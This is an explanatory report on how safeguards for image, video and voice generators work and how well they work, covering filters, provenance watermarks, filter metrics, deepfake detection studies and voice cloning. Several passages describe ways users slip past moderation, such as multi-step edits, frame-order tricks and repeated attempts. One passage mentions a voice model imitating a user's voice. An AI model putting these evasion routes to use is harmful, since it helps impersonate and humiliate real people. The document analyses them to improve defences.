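# Matching safeguards to realism, control and modality in image, video and voice generators

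## What are realism, control and modality, and what are safeguards?

Image, video and voice generators are AI models that produce pictures, film clips or speech from a written description, a photograph or a recording. People use them to retouch product shots, storyboard films and narrate training videos. The same models can make a real person appear to do or say something they never did, so the companies that release them add safeguards, which are any measures that limit misuse of a released model. People disagree about how strict those safeguards should be and whether they should get stricter as the models improve.

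A man might give an image editor a photograph of a colleague at her desk and ask for the same woman in a hotel bar. The editor keeps her face and replaces what surrounds it, producing a still picture of a recognisable person in a place she never visited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's September 2026 image model lets users change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details than before. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its risks, tests and safeguards.

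He passes the still to a video model. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes and edits 15-second clips, according to the company's announcement (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). The model has to generate what the photograph lacks, such as how the woman moves, how she laughs and what she looks like from the side, so the clip depicts conduct as well as a place and a pose. A photograph holds no sound, so he also needs a short recording of her speech, from which a voice model can produce sentences she never spoke. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* that Google's video editor builds a talking avatar from one selfie and a short voice recording. Google restricts those avatars to the account holder's own likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. If that restriction works, the man cannot make one of his colleague.

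### Three separate properties

Realism is how hard it is for a person to tell the output from an authentic photograph, recording or film. It depends on the viewer and the setting as well as the file, since a clip that looks real on a phone may look fake on a large screen. Researchers can measure it by mixing real and generated pictures and asking people to sort them. If people do no better than chance, realism has reached its maximum for that audience.

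Controllability is how precisely a user can determine the output, including by editing a supplied photo or reproducing a named person. It is judged against the user's intention, not against reality. Modality is the medium of a model's input or output, such as text, still image, video, voice or live interactive video. Unlike realism and controllability, it is a category rather than a matter of degree. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page lists separate models for images, for video with sound, for music and for interactive worlds, but the divisions between products are changing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's image tool can now turn a still into a moving GIF, so readers can no longer tell from the label "image model" which media a model produces.

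Realism and control don't always go together. That same OpenAI tool gives users a high degree of control when it animates a brand's cartoon mascot, keeping the character consistent through repeated edits, but nobody will mistake the mascot for a filmed animal. An image generator that accepts only text and can't copy a given face may produce a flawless photograph of a man in a bar, but it is nearly useless to the user with the photograph of his colleague, because the man it depicts will be someone else. A voice model can offer both high realism and high control while producing only audio.

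In actual releases, the properties tend to rise together, so it is hard to know which one a company is responding to when it changes its rules. OpenAI presented Images 2.5 as better at consistent editing and, in its system card, as capable of "heightened realism". On the model's launch page, OpenAI quoted a customer who praised edits that kept the character, composition and visual identity of the original, which is praise for control and would apply equally to a cartoon.

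### The safeguards a request meets

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data, which developers do before a model receives any requests, so that less unwanted material shapes what it can produce. For Images 2.5, OpenAI filtered the data to reduce personal information and used classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories, to reduce harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. This filtering does little to stop the hotel bar request, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of people and bars can already fulfill it.

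Other safeguards limit access or depend on the user's age. When Google released Omni 1.2 Flash, it limited access in the Gemini app to AI Ultra subscribers, though free users could try some of the features in two other products (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). Charging for access reduces the number of users but does not screen them for intent. Age limits are more targeted. Sora, the video app that OpenAI closed in April 2026, limited mature output on teenagers' accounts and prevented adults from starting conversations with teenagers (OpenAI, *Creating with Sora safely*, 2026).

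Once the man types his request, OpenAI runs a prompt check, in which a language model compares the request with the company's rules. If the request breaks them, the model blocks it before the image generator starts.

A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines the uploaded photograph, both alone and with the prompt. The combination matters because the photograph and the prompt can each be harmless separately. A portrait of a woman in a jacket breaks no rule, and "show this without the jacket" is a sensible instruction for a picture of a shop mannequin. Together they may be an attempt to create non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

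Some services also ask about consent at this point. Sora users who uploaded a photo of other people had to attest that those people had agreed, but a user could lie. Sora's "characters" feature left the decision to the person depicted, who recorded their own appearance and voice, chose who could use the result, and could revoke that permission at any time. OpenAI set stricter limits on videos made from uploaded photos of people than on videos made with characters, which was sensible because an uploader's attestation is much weaker evidence of consent.

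Another safeguard checks the output after generation. OpenAI's monitor inspects the finished image and, if it breaks the rules, blocks it before the user sees it. Video needs more checking. For Sora, OpenAI checked multiple frames of each clip and scanned transcripts of the generated speech. Because a transcript doesn't record how a voice sounds, checking it can stop a threat or a slur but still let through a harmless sentence in a voice copied without consent.

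If the image passes, the service marks it with provenance signals, which show where a file came from. One is metadata that follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. This metadata is a record made of assertions (for instance, that a certain tool created or edited the picture), a claim that connects the assertions to the signer, and a digital signature over the whole (C2PA, 2025). One compulsory assertion, the hard binding, cryptographically ties the record to the file's exact contents, so any change to the file invalidates the record. This exposes tampering, but ordinary handling can also break or remove the record. When a social network resizes a picture, the record often disappears or stops matching, even if no viewer could see a difference. Re-saving the picture in another format can also lose the record, unless the software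 supports the standard and writes a new record that lists the old file as an ingredient. A screenshot is a new file that never had a record. Even an intact signature only identifies the signer and shows that nobody has altered the record since, so the assertions may still be false.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, uses one neural network to embed a watermark by slightly changing the pixels of a finished image, and another to detect it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test, on 10,000 images, of the version Google offers to partners, using 30 everyday alterations such as rotation, compression and photo filters. With the detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked image in 1,000, it found the watermark 99.98% of the time on average, and 98.06% of the time when several alterations were combined at their harshest settings. A watermark will usually survive the re-saving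 or screenshot that destroys C2PA metadata, although OpenAI warns users that heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable. Those percentages are for ordinary handling. Against deliberate removal, Gowal and colleagues aim only to make attacks difficult and expensive, and they concede that perfect security is impossible. The tested watermark holds 136 bits, or 17 bytes, which is enough for an identifier but not for an editing history.

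The two signals have complementary weaknesses, which is why OpenAI uses both on its images, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A watermark can also point to a stored copy of the C2PA record, so a checker can recover the record after someone has stripped it from the file. Microsoft Research's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (2026) counts this linked arrangement among the few that allow high-confidence checks. Coverage varies by medium, and OpenAI's audio carries only SynthID. A negative result proves little in any medium, since the file may have lost its signals or come from another company's model. The signals also don't prevent misuse. The man can still send the picture to the whole office, and the signals help only recipients who check for them or whose software does.

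Account enforcement is based on a user's behavior across many requests. Checking one prompt would not reveal that a user has tried forty wordings of a blocked prompt. In its system card, OpenAI describes such a process for biological misuse. Automated systems and human reviewers look for repeated violations, and the company suspends some of the accounts responsible. Sora also let people report a video or a profile, which gave the company outside evidence.

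Nearly all of these safeguards sit outside the model, so their effect depends heavily on how a company releases it. In a staged product release, such as Google's with Omni 1.2 Flash, the company keeps the model on its own servers and widens access by subscription tier or by app. It can tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the product entirely, as OpenAI did with Sora. An open-weight model, such as the 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer's prompt checks, output monitor and account bans don't cover downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can try to remove any restraint built into the model by training it further.

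### Measuring a filter

Companies often publish two easily confused figures about their filters. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a filter catches. The unsafe-output rate is the share of test prompts for which a rule-breaking output reaches the user.

Suppose testers write 1,000 prompts designed to extract forbidden images. The model produces a forbidden image for 200 of them and something harmless for the rest. The filter catches 190 of the 200 forbidden images, so its recall is 95%. The other 10 reach the user, so the unsafe-output rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Now suppose a second model has learned to steer most such requests towards something acceptable. It produces only 50 forbidden images from the same prompts, and its filter catches 40. Recall is only 80%, but 10 forbidden images still reach the user, so the unsafe-output rate is still 1%.

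OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports safeguard tests of Images 2.0, the company's April 2026 image model. In standard mode, the model produced 685 violating images out of 3,112, and the safeguards caught 658 of them, a recall of 96.1%. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons about a request before drawing, recall was only 87.5%. But thinking mode produced far fewer violating images to begin with, so its unsafe-output rate was about 0.8%, compared with about 0.9% in standard mode. Comparing the modes on recall alone would have made thinking mode seem much less safe.

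Both figures depend on the prompts and on whoever grades the results. OpenAI reported an unsafe-output rate of 1.64% for the same Images 2.0 when it served as the baseline in a separate test five months later, so rates from different tests are a poor basis for ranking products. Neither figure shows how many acceptable requests are blocked. A filter that blocked every request would score 100% on recall and 0% on unsafe output, but nobody could use the product. The figures also don't measure how many forbidden images are made, which depends on how many people try. OpenAI counts 4 billion images a week across its services. If one request in 100,000 were an attempt of the kind tested, an unsafe-output rate of 1% would let through about 400 forbidden images each week.

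### The proposition and its tests

Stringency is how much a set of safeguards restricts who may use a model and which inputs and outputs are allowed, and how strictly the company enforces those limits. The claim to examine is that stringency should rise with capability, meaning realism, controllability and the range of modalities. OpenAI made a version of this claim when it wrote that it had tightened its policies for Sora relative to image generation because the app was more realistic and added motion and audio. That explanation covers realism and modality but not control, even though some of Sora's strictest rules applied to uploaded photographs of real people, which gave users more control over whose face appeared.

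Judging whether companies follow the proposition, as opposed to whether it is right, requires a policy with a specified trigger, meaning a stated condition that brings stricter safeguards into force. "Greater realism" doesn't specify how much realism is enough. A capability threshold, which is a level of ability set in advance, would have to be more definite. For example, it might specify what share of viewers must be unable to tell a model's portraits from photographs, and which controls apply once the model passes that level.

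Outsiders must also be able to verify the controls, which is easier for some safeguards than for others. Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's public checking tool and learn whether it finds a provenance signal, but reproducing the 96.1% recall figure would require OpenAI's test prompts and its grader.

The remaining test is whether safeguards are consistent over time and between companies. A company that tightens its rules for one model and relaxes them for a more capable successor is not following the proposition, whatever its written policy. Differences between companies also matter in practice, because if one service refuses to put the woman in the hotel bar and another with an equally good model agrees, the man can just open an account with the second.

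## Does more realistic output do more harm?

Generated media can do harm in at least four ways. It can deceive a viewer about what happened, humiliate or sexually abuse the person it depicts, help a criminal defraud someone, or weaken people's trust in genuine recordings. Deception and fraud get worse as output becomes more realistic, but only up to the point where people can no longer tell it from the real thing. Distrust also requires some realism, though it depends less on any particular model than on what people think generators can do. Humiliation and sexual abuse barely depend on realism once the person is recognisable.

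### How well people tell real from generated

Generated faces became convincing early. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked people to distinguish photographs of real faces from faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator of the time. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, people could hardly tell the two apart and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy.

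*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. That interval includes 50%, so people may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was 62.1% for audio, 57.3% for video and 53.2% for images, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the three reliably.

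Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two recordings each. They then played single clips, some real and some cloned, to 300 listeners. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which is better than guessing but not good enough to rely on.

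Newer portraits are easier to spot than the early StyleGAN2 faces. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each, drawn from real photographs and from images made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. Average accuracy was 85.2%. On phones, participants who said they had looked at texture or for a painting-like appearance scored slightly higher than the rest. A newer model isn't necessarily more realistic. ChatGPT-4o can follow written instructions, which StyleGAN2 could not, but people recognized its portraits as generated far more often than StyleGAN2's. This may be partly because the public has had three more years to learn what generated pictures look like. OpenAI has released at least three image models since the study's portraits were made, so the 85% may no longer hold.

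Accuracy also depended on the viewer's age and device. It fell by about six percentage points per decade of age among people using phones and about two among people using computers. A capability threshold such as "most viewers can't tell" would therefore give different results for different audiences. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared AI models with human judges on portraits from the same two generators and found that the best models now beat young adults, so software may outperform all of these audiences.

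People have more trouble telling real video from generated video. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people with no professional background in AI or video watched 36 silent clips, half of them real. They judged 60% of the clips correctly overall, but caught only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from text. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults were 62.5% accurate on clips of everyday scenes, with real clips mixed equally with output from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney.

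*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) found the widest spread in detection rates between generators. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged five-second silent clips of a person speaking. They correctly labelled 52.6% of the clips from seven recent generators and 76.0% of the real ones. They detected 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, had made from the first frame of a real video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of nearly 18,000 videos. They detected 60.3% of the generated ones but only 45.1% of those from the commercial model Kling.

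The share of fakes that people catch is hard to interpret alone, because people also call some genuine recordings fake. Comparing how often they accept fakes and genuine recordings as real is more useful.

| Source | Generated material | Generated items accepted as genuine | Genuine items accepted as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 15% | 86% |
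| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones from ElevenLabs | 39% | 67% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis footage from Kling | 48% | 72% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 clips made from text | 57% | 64% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Speakers, all seven generators | 47% | 76% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Speakers, LTX 2.3 clips made from a real frame | 75% | 76% |

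### Where deception levels off

The volunteers called 24% of the real clips fake. Someone who could not tell the clips apart would call generated ones fake just as often, so 24% is the score to expect for a generated clip with no visible flaw. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% barely above chance, but at that score the volunteers were still catching many fakes. They could barely tell the LTX clips, at 25.2%, from real ones, as the researchers point out.

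The same reasoning gives a general limit, which is that better visuals can't normally make viewers accept generated items more often than genuine ones. If *h* is the share of generated items that viewers call fake and *f* is the share of genuine items that they call fake, then with equal numbers of each, accuracy is ½ + (*h* − *f*)/2. Accuracy falls to 50% when *h* equals *f*, and viewers then accept both kinds of item at the rate 1 − *f*. In this test the limit is 76%. The LTX clips already reach 74.8%, so a visually perfect successor would fool about one more viewer in a hundred. Raising the average of all the generators in the test to the same limit would fool about 29 more in a hundred.

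Tightening safeguards as realism rises therefore makes sense while *h* is still well above *f*. Once the two are equal, every later model gets the same result on a realism test, so a company that relied on that test alone would never have a reason to tighten safeguards again. It would also have no reason to relax them, since people would remain just as easy to fool.

The limit applies only to the kind of material tested. People who do no better than chance at spotting a fake in five silent seconds of a talking head might do much better with a minute of footage and sound. A model that could stay convincing for a minute would then deceive more people, even if its short clips could not become any more convincing.

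How reliably a model produces convincing clips also affects how much harm it can do. For the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, designers generated several candidates for each clip and kept the best. Suppose one clip in twenty from a model is good enough to deceive. A better model may make the other nineteen good enough too, without making the best one more convincing. More fakes would then circulate, but a test on hand-picked clips would show no change.

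The limit is also not absolute, because people might find some synthetic material more believable than the real thing. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* looked for this effect in voices. Overall, listeners did not label AI voices human more often than real ones, but for some speakers they labeled the clone human more often than the real voice.

These experiments probably understate how often people are fooled in daily life, because every participant knew to look for fakes, while someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't checking for them.

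### Does a convincing video change minds?

A video can convince viewers that a politician said something without changing their attitudes much. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, measured these effects separately in experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips, mostly political advertisements and popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or received nothing. Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the events had happened by 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations, but moved attitudes by only 0.08 to 0.11.

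The clips were genuine footage, which is as realistic as video can be. Their advantage over a transcript therefore suggests an upper limit on what extra realism could add, and that limit is low for policy questions like these.

In 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested fabricated material on a representative sample of 5,724 Americans. They placed an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a presidential candidate, in a mock news feed. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it. The video worsened people's view of Warren only slightly more than the other formats did, a difference the researchers judged insignificant.

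The clip's content mattered far more than its medium. In a second experiment, only 21% of respondents spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about a tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. The clips also differed in quality, so plausibility can't explain the whole gap, but better rendering would hardly have made the resignation believable.

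However, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to reputations, whereas text-only fakes did not. Wittenberg and colleagues measured agreement with policy claims, which may be harder to shift than an opinion of a person. This difference can't explain the Warren result, but she was nationally known, and many respondents had presumably made up their minds about her. A private person doesn't have that protection. The finding that video adds little is most reliable for political issues and famous politicians, and it would be a mistake to assume it holds for the colleague in the hotel bar.

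People who are deceived can also spread the deception. Xue and colleagues found that participants whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share the clips they saw. This finding is a correlation and concerns intentions to share, but it suggests that realistic output does some of its harm by making people too sure of what they saw.

### Fraud depends on a match with a particular person

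The victim of a fake phone call wants to know whether the voice is their daughter's, and probably isn't wondering whether a computer made it. In a separate test of speaker identity, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 304 other listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. Listeners said "same person" for about 80% of the pairs that combined a real recording with a clone of that speaker. The typical listener said so for every pair of real recordings of one person, but for only 11% of the pairs from two people with similar voices.

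A voice clone that most listeners would identify as synthetic if asked may still pass as someone's daughter. Fraud needs less realism than tests of whether listeners can spot synthetic voices suggest, but it does need a close match with one person's voice, which depends on how controllable the generator is.

The 80% rate is somewhat below the rate for real pairs, so better cloning would probably make such calls more effective until the gap closes. These rates don't measure how many people would pay. The clips in this study averaged about five seconds, and listeners heard the two voices one after the other, while a victim compares the caller with a memory, over a phone line, perhaps in a panic. The panic and the poor line presumably help the criminal, but a long conversation gives the victim time to ask something only the real daughter would know.

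### Doubt about genuine recordings

A politician caught on tape can say that the tape is fake. The excuse works only if people think such a fake could exist, so this harm depends on realistic generators existing somewhere. But nobody has to generate anything in the case at hand, and one additional realistic model is unlikely to change what the public thinks is possible.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, measured how much falsely calling a video fake can reduce its influence on viewers. In one of their three experiments, participants watched an unedited video of an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe. Among those given no warning, 89.7% judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 65.8% of those falsely told it was a deepfake.

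People also doubt footage without being told to, especially when it is politically unwelcome. In the 2020 experiments by Barari, Lucas and Munger, half of Republicans but a fifth of Democrats accepted real leaked footage of Barack Obama talking to the Russian president. Video generators were far cruder then, which suggests that partisanship explains much of this doubt, though it doesn't show that better generators have made no difference.

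Growing distrust would also lower the limit on deception described above. If people judged half of all genuine clips to be fake, a perfect fake would fool only half its viewers. A company that tracked only how many people its videos deceived would see that as progress, even though the public would have lost much of the value of real recordings.

### Images that everyone knows are fake

A reliable label greatly reduces a deepfake's influence but does not remove it, because some viewers rely on the video even when they believe it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants, before they watched a fake confession, that it had been identified as a deepfake. In the experiments that included an unwarned group, the warning reduced the share who judged the person guilty because of the video from 86.5% to 47.1% for a confession to bribery, and from 87.5% to 56.0% for a vegan influencer's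 admission to eating meat. Even among those who said they believed the video was fake, between 45% and 54% still relied on it, depending on the experiment.

The researchers acknowledge that, because the official and the influencer were fictional, participants may instead have treated the fake confession as a clue about the story, much as they would a scene in a film. That could inflate the figures considerably. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from two experiments of 1,250 people each, using a fake witness who accuses a politician of a hit-and-run. The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not remove it. That case was also fictional, so the similar result does little to rule out this explanation. A more secure conclusion is that labels and provenance signals are only a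 partial remedy for deception, even when people notice them.

Studies suggest that a clip can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers don't find it credible. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) describes an experiment with 802 people that compared a deepfake, a crude manual edit and a real video in a false context, all carrying the same message. People found the deepfake and the crude edit hard to believe, but both still left a false impression, and the deepfake also harmed perceptions of the politician. In *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies*, viewers found deepfakes with implausible content less credible than a plausible one, but the implausible ones did more to delegitimise the politician. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research led by Michael Hameleers in which fake clips lowered support for politicians even when viewers suspected the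 footage was fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the harm.

These studies measured what an audience thought of a public figure, not what the depicted person went through, so they are only indirect evidence about non-consensual intimate imagery. For that imagery, the case rests mainly on how the abuse works. Suppose the man from the previous section makes a sexual image of his colleague and sends it to the whole office with a note saying that he made it with AI. Nobody is deceived, but she still has to work among people who have seen a sexual image of her that she never agreed to, and who know that one of them chose to make it. A label stating that the image is synthetic would change none of this, because everyone already knows. During the January 2026 Grok episode, users asked for sexualised edits in public replies to women's photographs, so onlookers could often see the request beside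 the result.

This abuse requires a recognisable likeness, which takes much less than photographic quality. A crude composite or a drawing may be enough to humiliate a woman if her colleagues recognise her. Greater realism can still make matters worse, because an image that passes for a photograph can also deceive an employer or a partner, and it gives a blackmailer a stronger threat. These additional harms come from deception, and they level off as other harms from deception do. The humiliation begins as soon as she is recognisable, so a safeguard that applied only to output viewers could mistake for a photograph, a condition in some legal definitions of a deepfake, would not cover the cruder images that already humiliate her.

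## What do editing, motion, voice and live output add?

A generator that accepts only text can rarely produce a recognisable picture of a private person, because the request doesn't show what she looks like. It may draw a recognisable celebrity if photographs of them were common in its training data, so blocking famous names in prompts covers much of the risk to real people. Editing, motion, voice and live output each remove a limit of this kind, so safeguards that were adequate before are no longer enough.

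### Editing brings in a real person

When a product accepts photographs, users can supply a face instead of a name. A prompt such as "Put this woman in a hotel bar" contains no name to block, and it works for anyone whose picture the user has. In an addendum to its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) listed image-to-image generation among the capabilities that set its new image generator apart from earlier models and created new risks.

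A photograph also contains facts that the prompt may leave out, such as the subject's age. The same request for a swimsuit picture may be ordinary when the photo shows an adult model and unacceptable when it shows a child. For Images 2.5, OpenAI runs several sets of checks on the higher-risk categories involving minors. A prompt can also be uninformative because the model adds content. In the thinking mode of OpenAI's Images 2.0, the model can search the web and develop a basic prompt into a researched picture, so much of the content may come from neither the prompt nor the upload.

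This is why a service has to judge the prompt and the photo together, as in the earlier example of the jacket. It can then predict fairly well what the edited picture will show, but it can't tell whether the woman agreed to it. One man might edit a photo of his wife and another a photo of his colleague, using equally innocent pictures and the same instruction. A hotel bar breaks no content rule, so a filter that looks for nudity or violence will probably pass both requests. To tell them apart, the service would need evidence of consent, such as the recording Sora required for its characters, which would be a heavy requirement for someone who only wants to brighten a holiday photo.

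Users can also spread a request over several edits. The man changes the office to a bar, then the jacket to a dress, then adds a stranger's arm around her waist. SiliconANGLE reports that Images 2.0 often degraded details during targeted edits, which presumably made it harder to keep a face intact through a long series. Images 2.5 preserves distinctive facial features more reliably through repeated edits. That helps someone illustrating a children's book, but it also removes an accidental obstacle to misuse. Because each edit is small, a filter that compares only the latest instruction with the latest picture might pass every one, so the service also needs to check the whole conversation or compare the result with the photo the user first uploaded.

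### Motion gives meaning to the order of frames

Animation lets the man depict his colleague doing something. Suppose a clip shows her taking a wallet out of her handbag and slipping it back into a coat on a chair. If the clip is played backwards, it shows her stealing the wallet. Both clips contain the same frames, so a filter that checks each frame separately must give the same result for both. A check has to consider the order of the frames to tell the clips apart.

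OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes checks that partly address this. OpenAI ran safety models on the prompt, frames from the finished video, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. A description can state that a woman took a wallet from a coat, which no single frame establishes. But it helps only if the model that writes it detects the theft, since a description such as "a woman stands beside a chair" would pass.

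Video is hard to filter even when one frame is plainly forbidden, because each clip has so many frames. A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360. If a service checks one frame per second and the forbidden picture lasts a quarter of a second, it has a one in four chance of checking a frame that shows the picture. Checking every frame ensures that the filter examines the picture, but also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 1,000, independently of its other errors, it would flag about 30% of harmless clips (1 − 0.999³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors tend to cluster and the true share would be lower. A company might still respond by making the filter less sensitive, which would reduce its recall.

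OpenAI brought these problems into an image product in November 2026, when Images 2.6 began to make animated GIFs. Its moderation of these GIFs has a reported overall recall of 77.7%, so it would miss 223 of every 1,000 rule-breaking GIFs like those in the test. Recall was 96.1% for still pictures from Images 2.0 in standard mode, but the figures come from different tests, and the gap may partly reflect harder material in the GIF test.

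The overall figure also doesn't show which kinds of GIF the filter misses. It might catch nearly every GIF that contains a forbidden frame but hardly any whose meaning depends on the sequence of frames, or it might miss about a fifth of each kind. In the first case, OpenAI would need a model that follows events over time, and in the second, a more sensitive frame filter might be enough.

### How a model copies a voice

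Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI began developing in late 2022, needs a 15-second recording of a speaker and its transcript to copy their voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model is trained on many recordings paired with transcripts, and learns to predict the sounds a speaker is most likely to make for a given text, across a range of voices, accents and styles. To copy a new voice, it starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how the person in the sample would say the new words.

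OpenAI's Voice Engine takes a speech sample as an input, like a photograph attached to an editing request, so OpenAI does not retrain the model for each speaker. Retraining would take time and create a separate job that staff could review. Anyone who has posted a short video of themselves talking has probably already published enough speech to serve as the sample.

The main new misuse is impersonation by sound alone. "Mum, it's me, I've lost my phone" breaks no rule as text, so checking the transcript won't stop it. Checking the voice sample alongside the text helps less than checking an uploaded photograph alongside a prompt. The photograph may show that its subject is a child or is partly undressed, but a clean recording of an adult reveals little about whether a sentence in that voice would be abusive. Impersonation can also fool machines. OpenAI listed phasing out voice-based authentication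 for bank accounts as one aim of its Voice Engine preview. Listening tests like the one by Barrington and colleagues do not measure that risk because they test human listeners, not the bank's software.

### Why a fixed set of voices is stronger

A filter for cloned voices has to determine whether an unfamiliar speaker consented, usually with nothing to compare the recording against. A criminal can also keep trying. If a filter caught 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts resemble one another, so the chance could be lower, but persistence still improves the odds. Offering only preset voices, with no way to upload a sample, removes that advantage.

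OpenAI used this control in the speech service it released to developers in November 2023. The service ran on Voice Engine, a model that could copy other voices, but it offered only six, each made from a 15-second recording by a professional voice actor. The restriction was part of the product, not the model, so anyone who obtained a copy of the model could have ignored it.

The control becomes less secure when users talk to the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), one neural network processes all of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs, including audio. A user who speaks to it therefore supplies a voice sample, even if the product has no upload button. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) reports that the voice assistant sometimes imitated the user's voice during testing. OpenAI had planned to limit GPT-4o's audio to preset voices, but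 specifying a voice doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

Even then, a fixed set of voices makes checking easier. Software can compare the output with the preset voice the user selected and stop it if the two differ too much. It does not have to identify whose voice has appeared or find out whether that person consented.

Limiting a generator to preset voices rules out legitimate cloning, for instance by someone who is losing the ability to speak and wants to keep their own voice. It also protects only against someone copying a real person's voice, so a preset voice can still be used to read out a fake message from a bank.

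### What the GPT-Live scores measure

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 in July 2026 to replace the model behind its Advanced Voice Mode. It is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two tests of how safely the old and new models respond, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

The test on real prompts used recordings of voice conversations that people had agreed to share. OpenAI removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated a response from each model and graded it. For the synthetic test, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its own safety policies, converted them to speech and played them to the models.

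| Category | Older model, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Older model, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
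| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

On synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored higher than the older model in every category, with scores ranging from 0.84 to 1.00, compared with 0.57 to 0.90. The results on real prompts were more mixed. The score for illicit behaviour improved greatly, three other scores barely changed, and the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, though OpenAI says this difference is not statistically significant. On synthetic prompts, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. A model may handle a clear, purpose-written request well and still do worse in a long conversation with someone who is gradually coming to depend on it. OpenAI warns that strong synthetic results may not carry over to real use.

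OpenAI's choice of prompts also favours the newer model. It built the real-prompt test around cases where the older models were not yet giving ideal responses, and aimed the synthetic test at areas where it expected existing models to do worst. Suppose two models each fail a random tenth of all requests. A test made only of requests that the first one failed would make the second look far better, even though neither is safer. This probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 0.63 to 0.97, but it makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. OpenAI says that neither test estimates how often the models fail in ordinary use.

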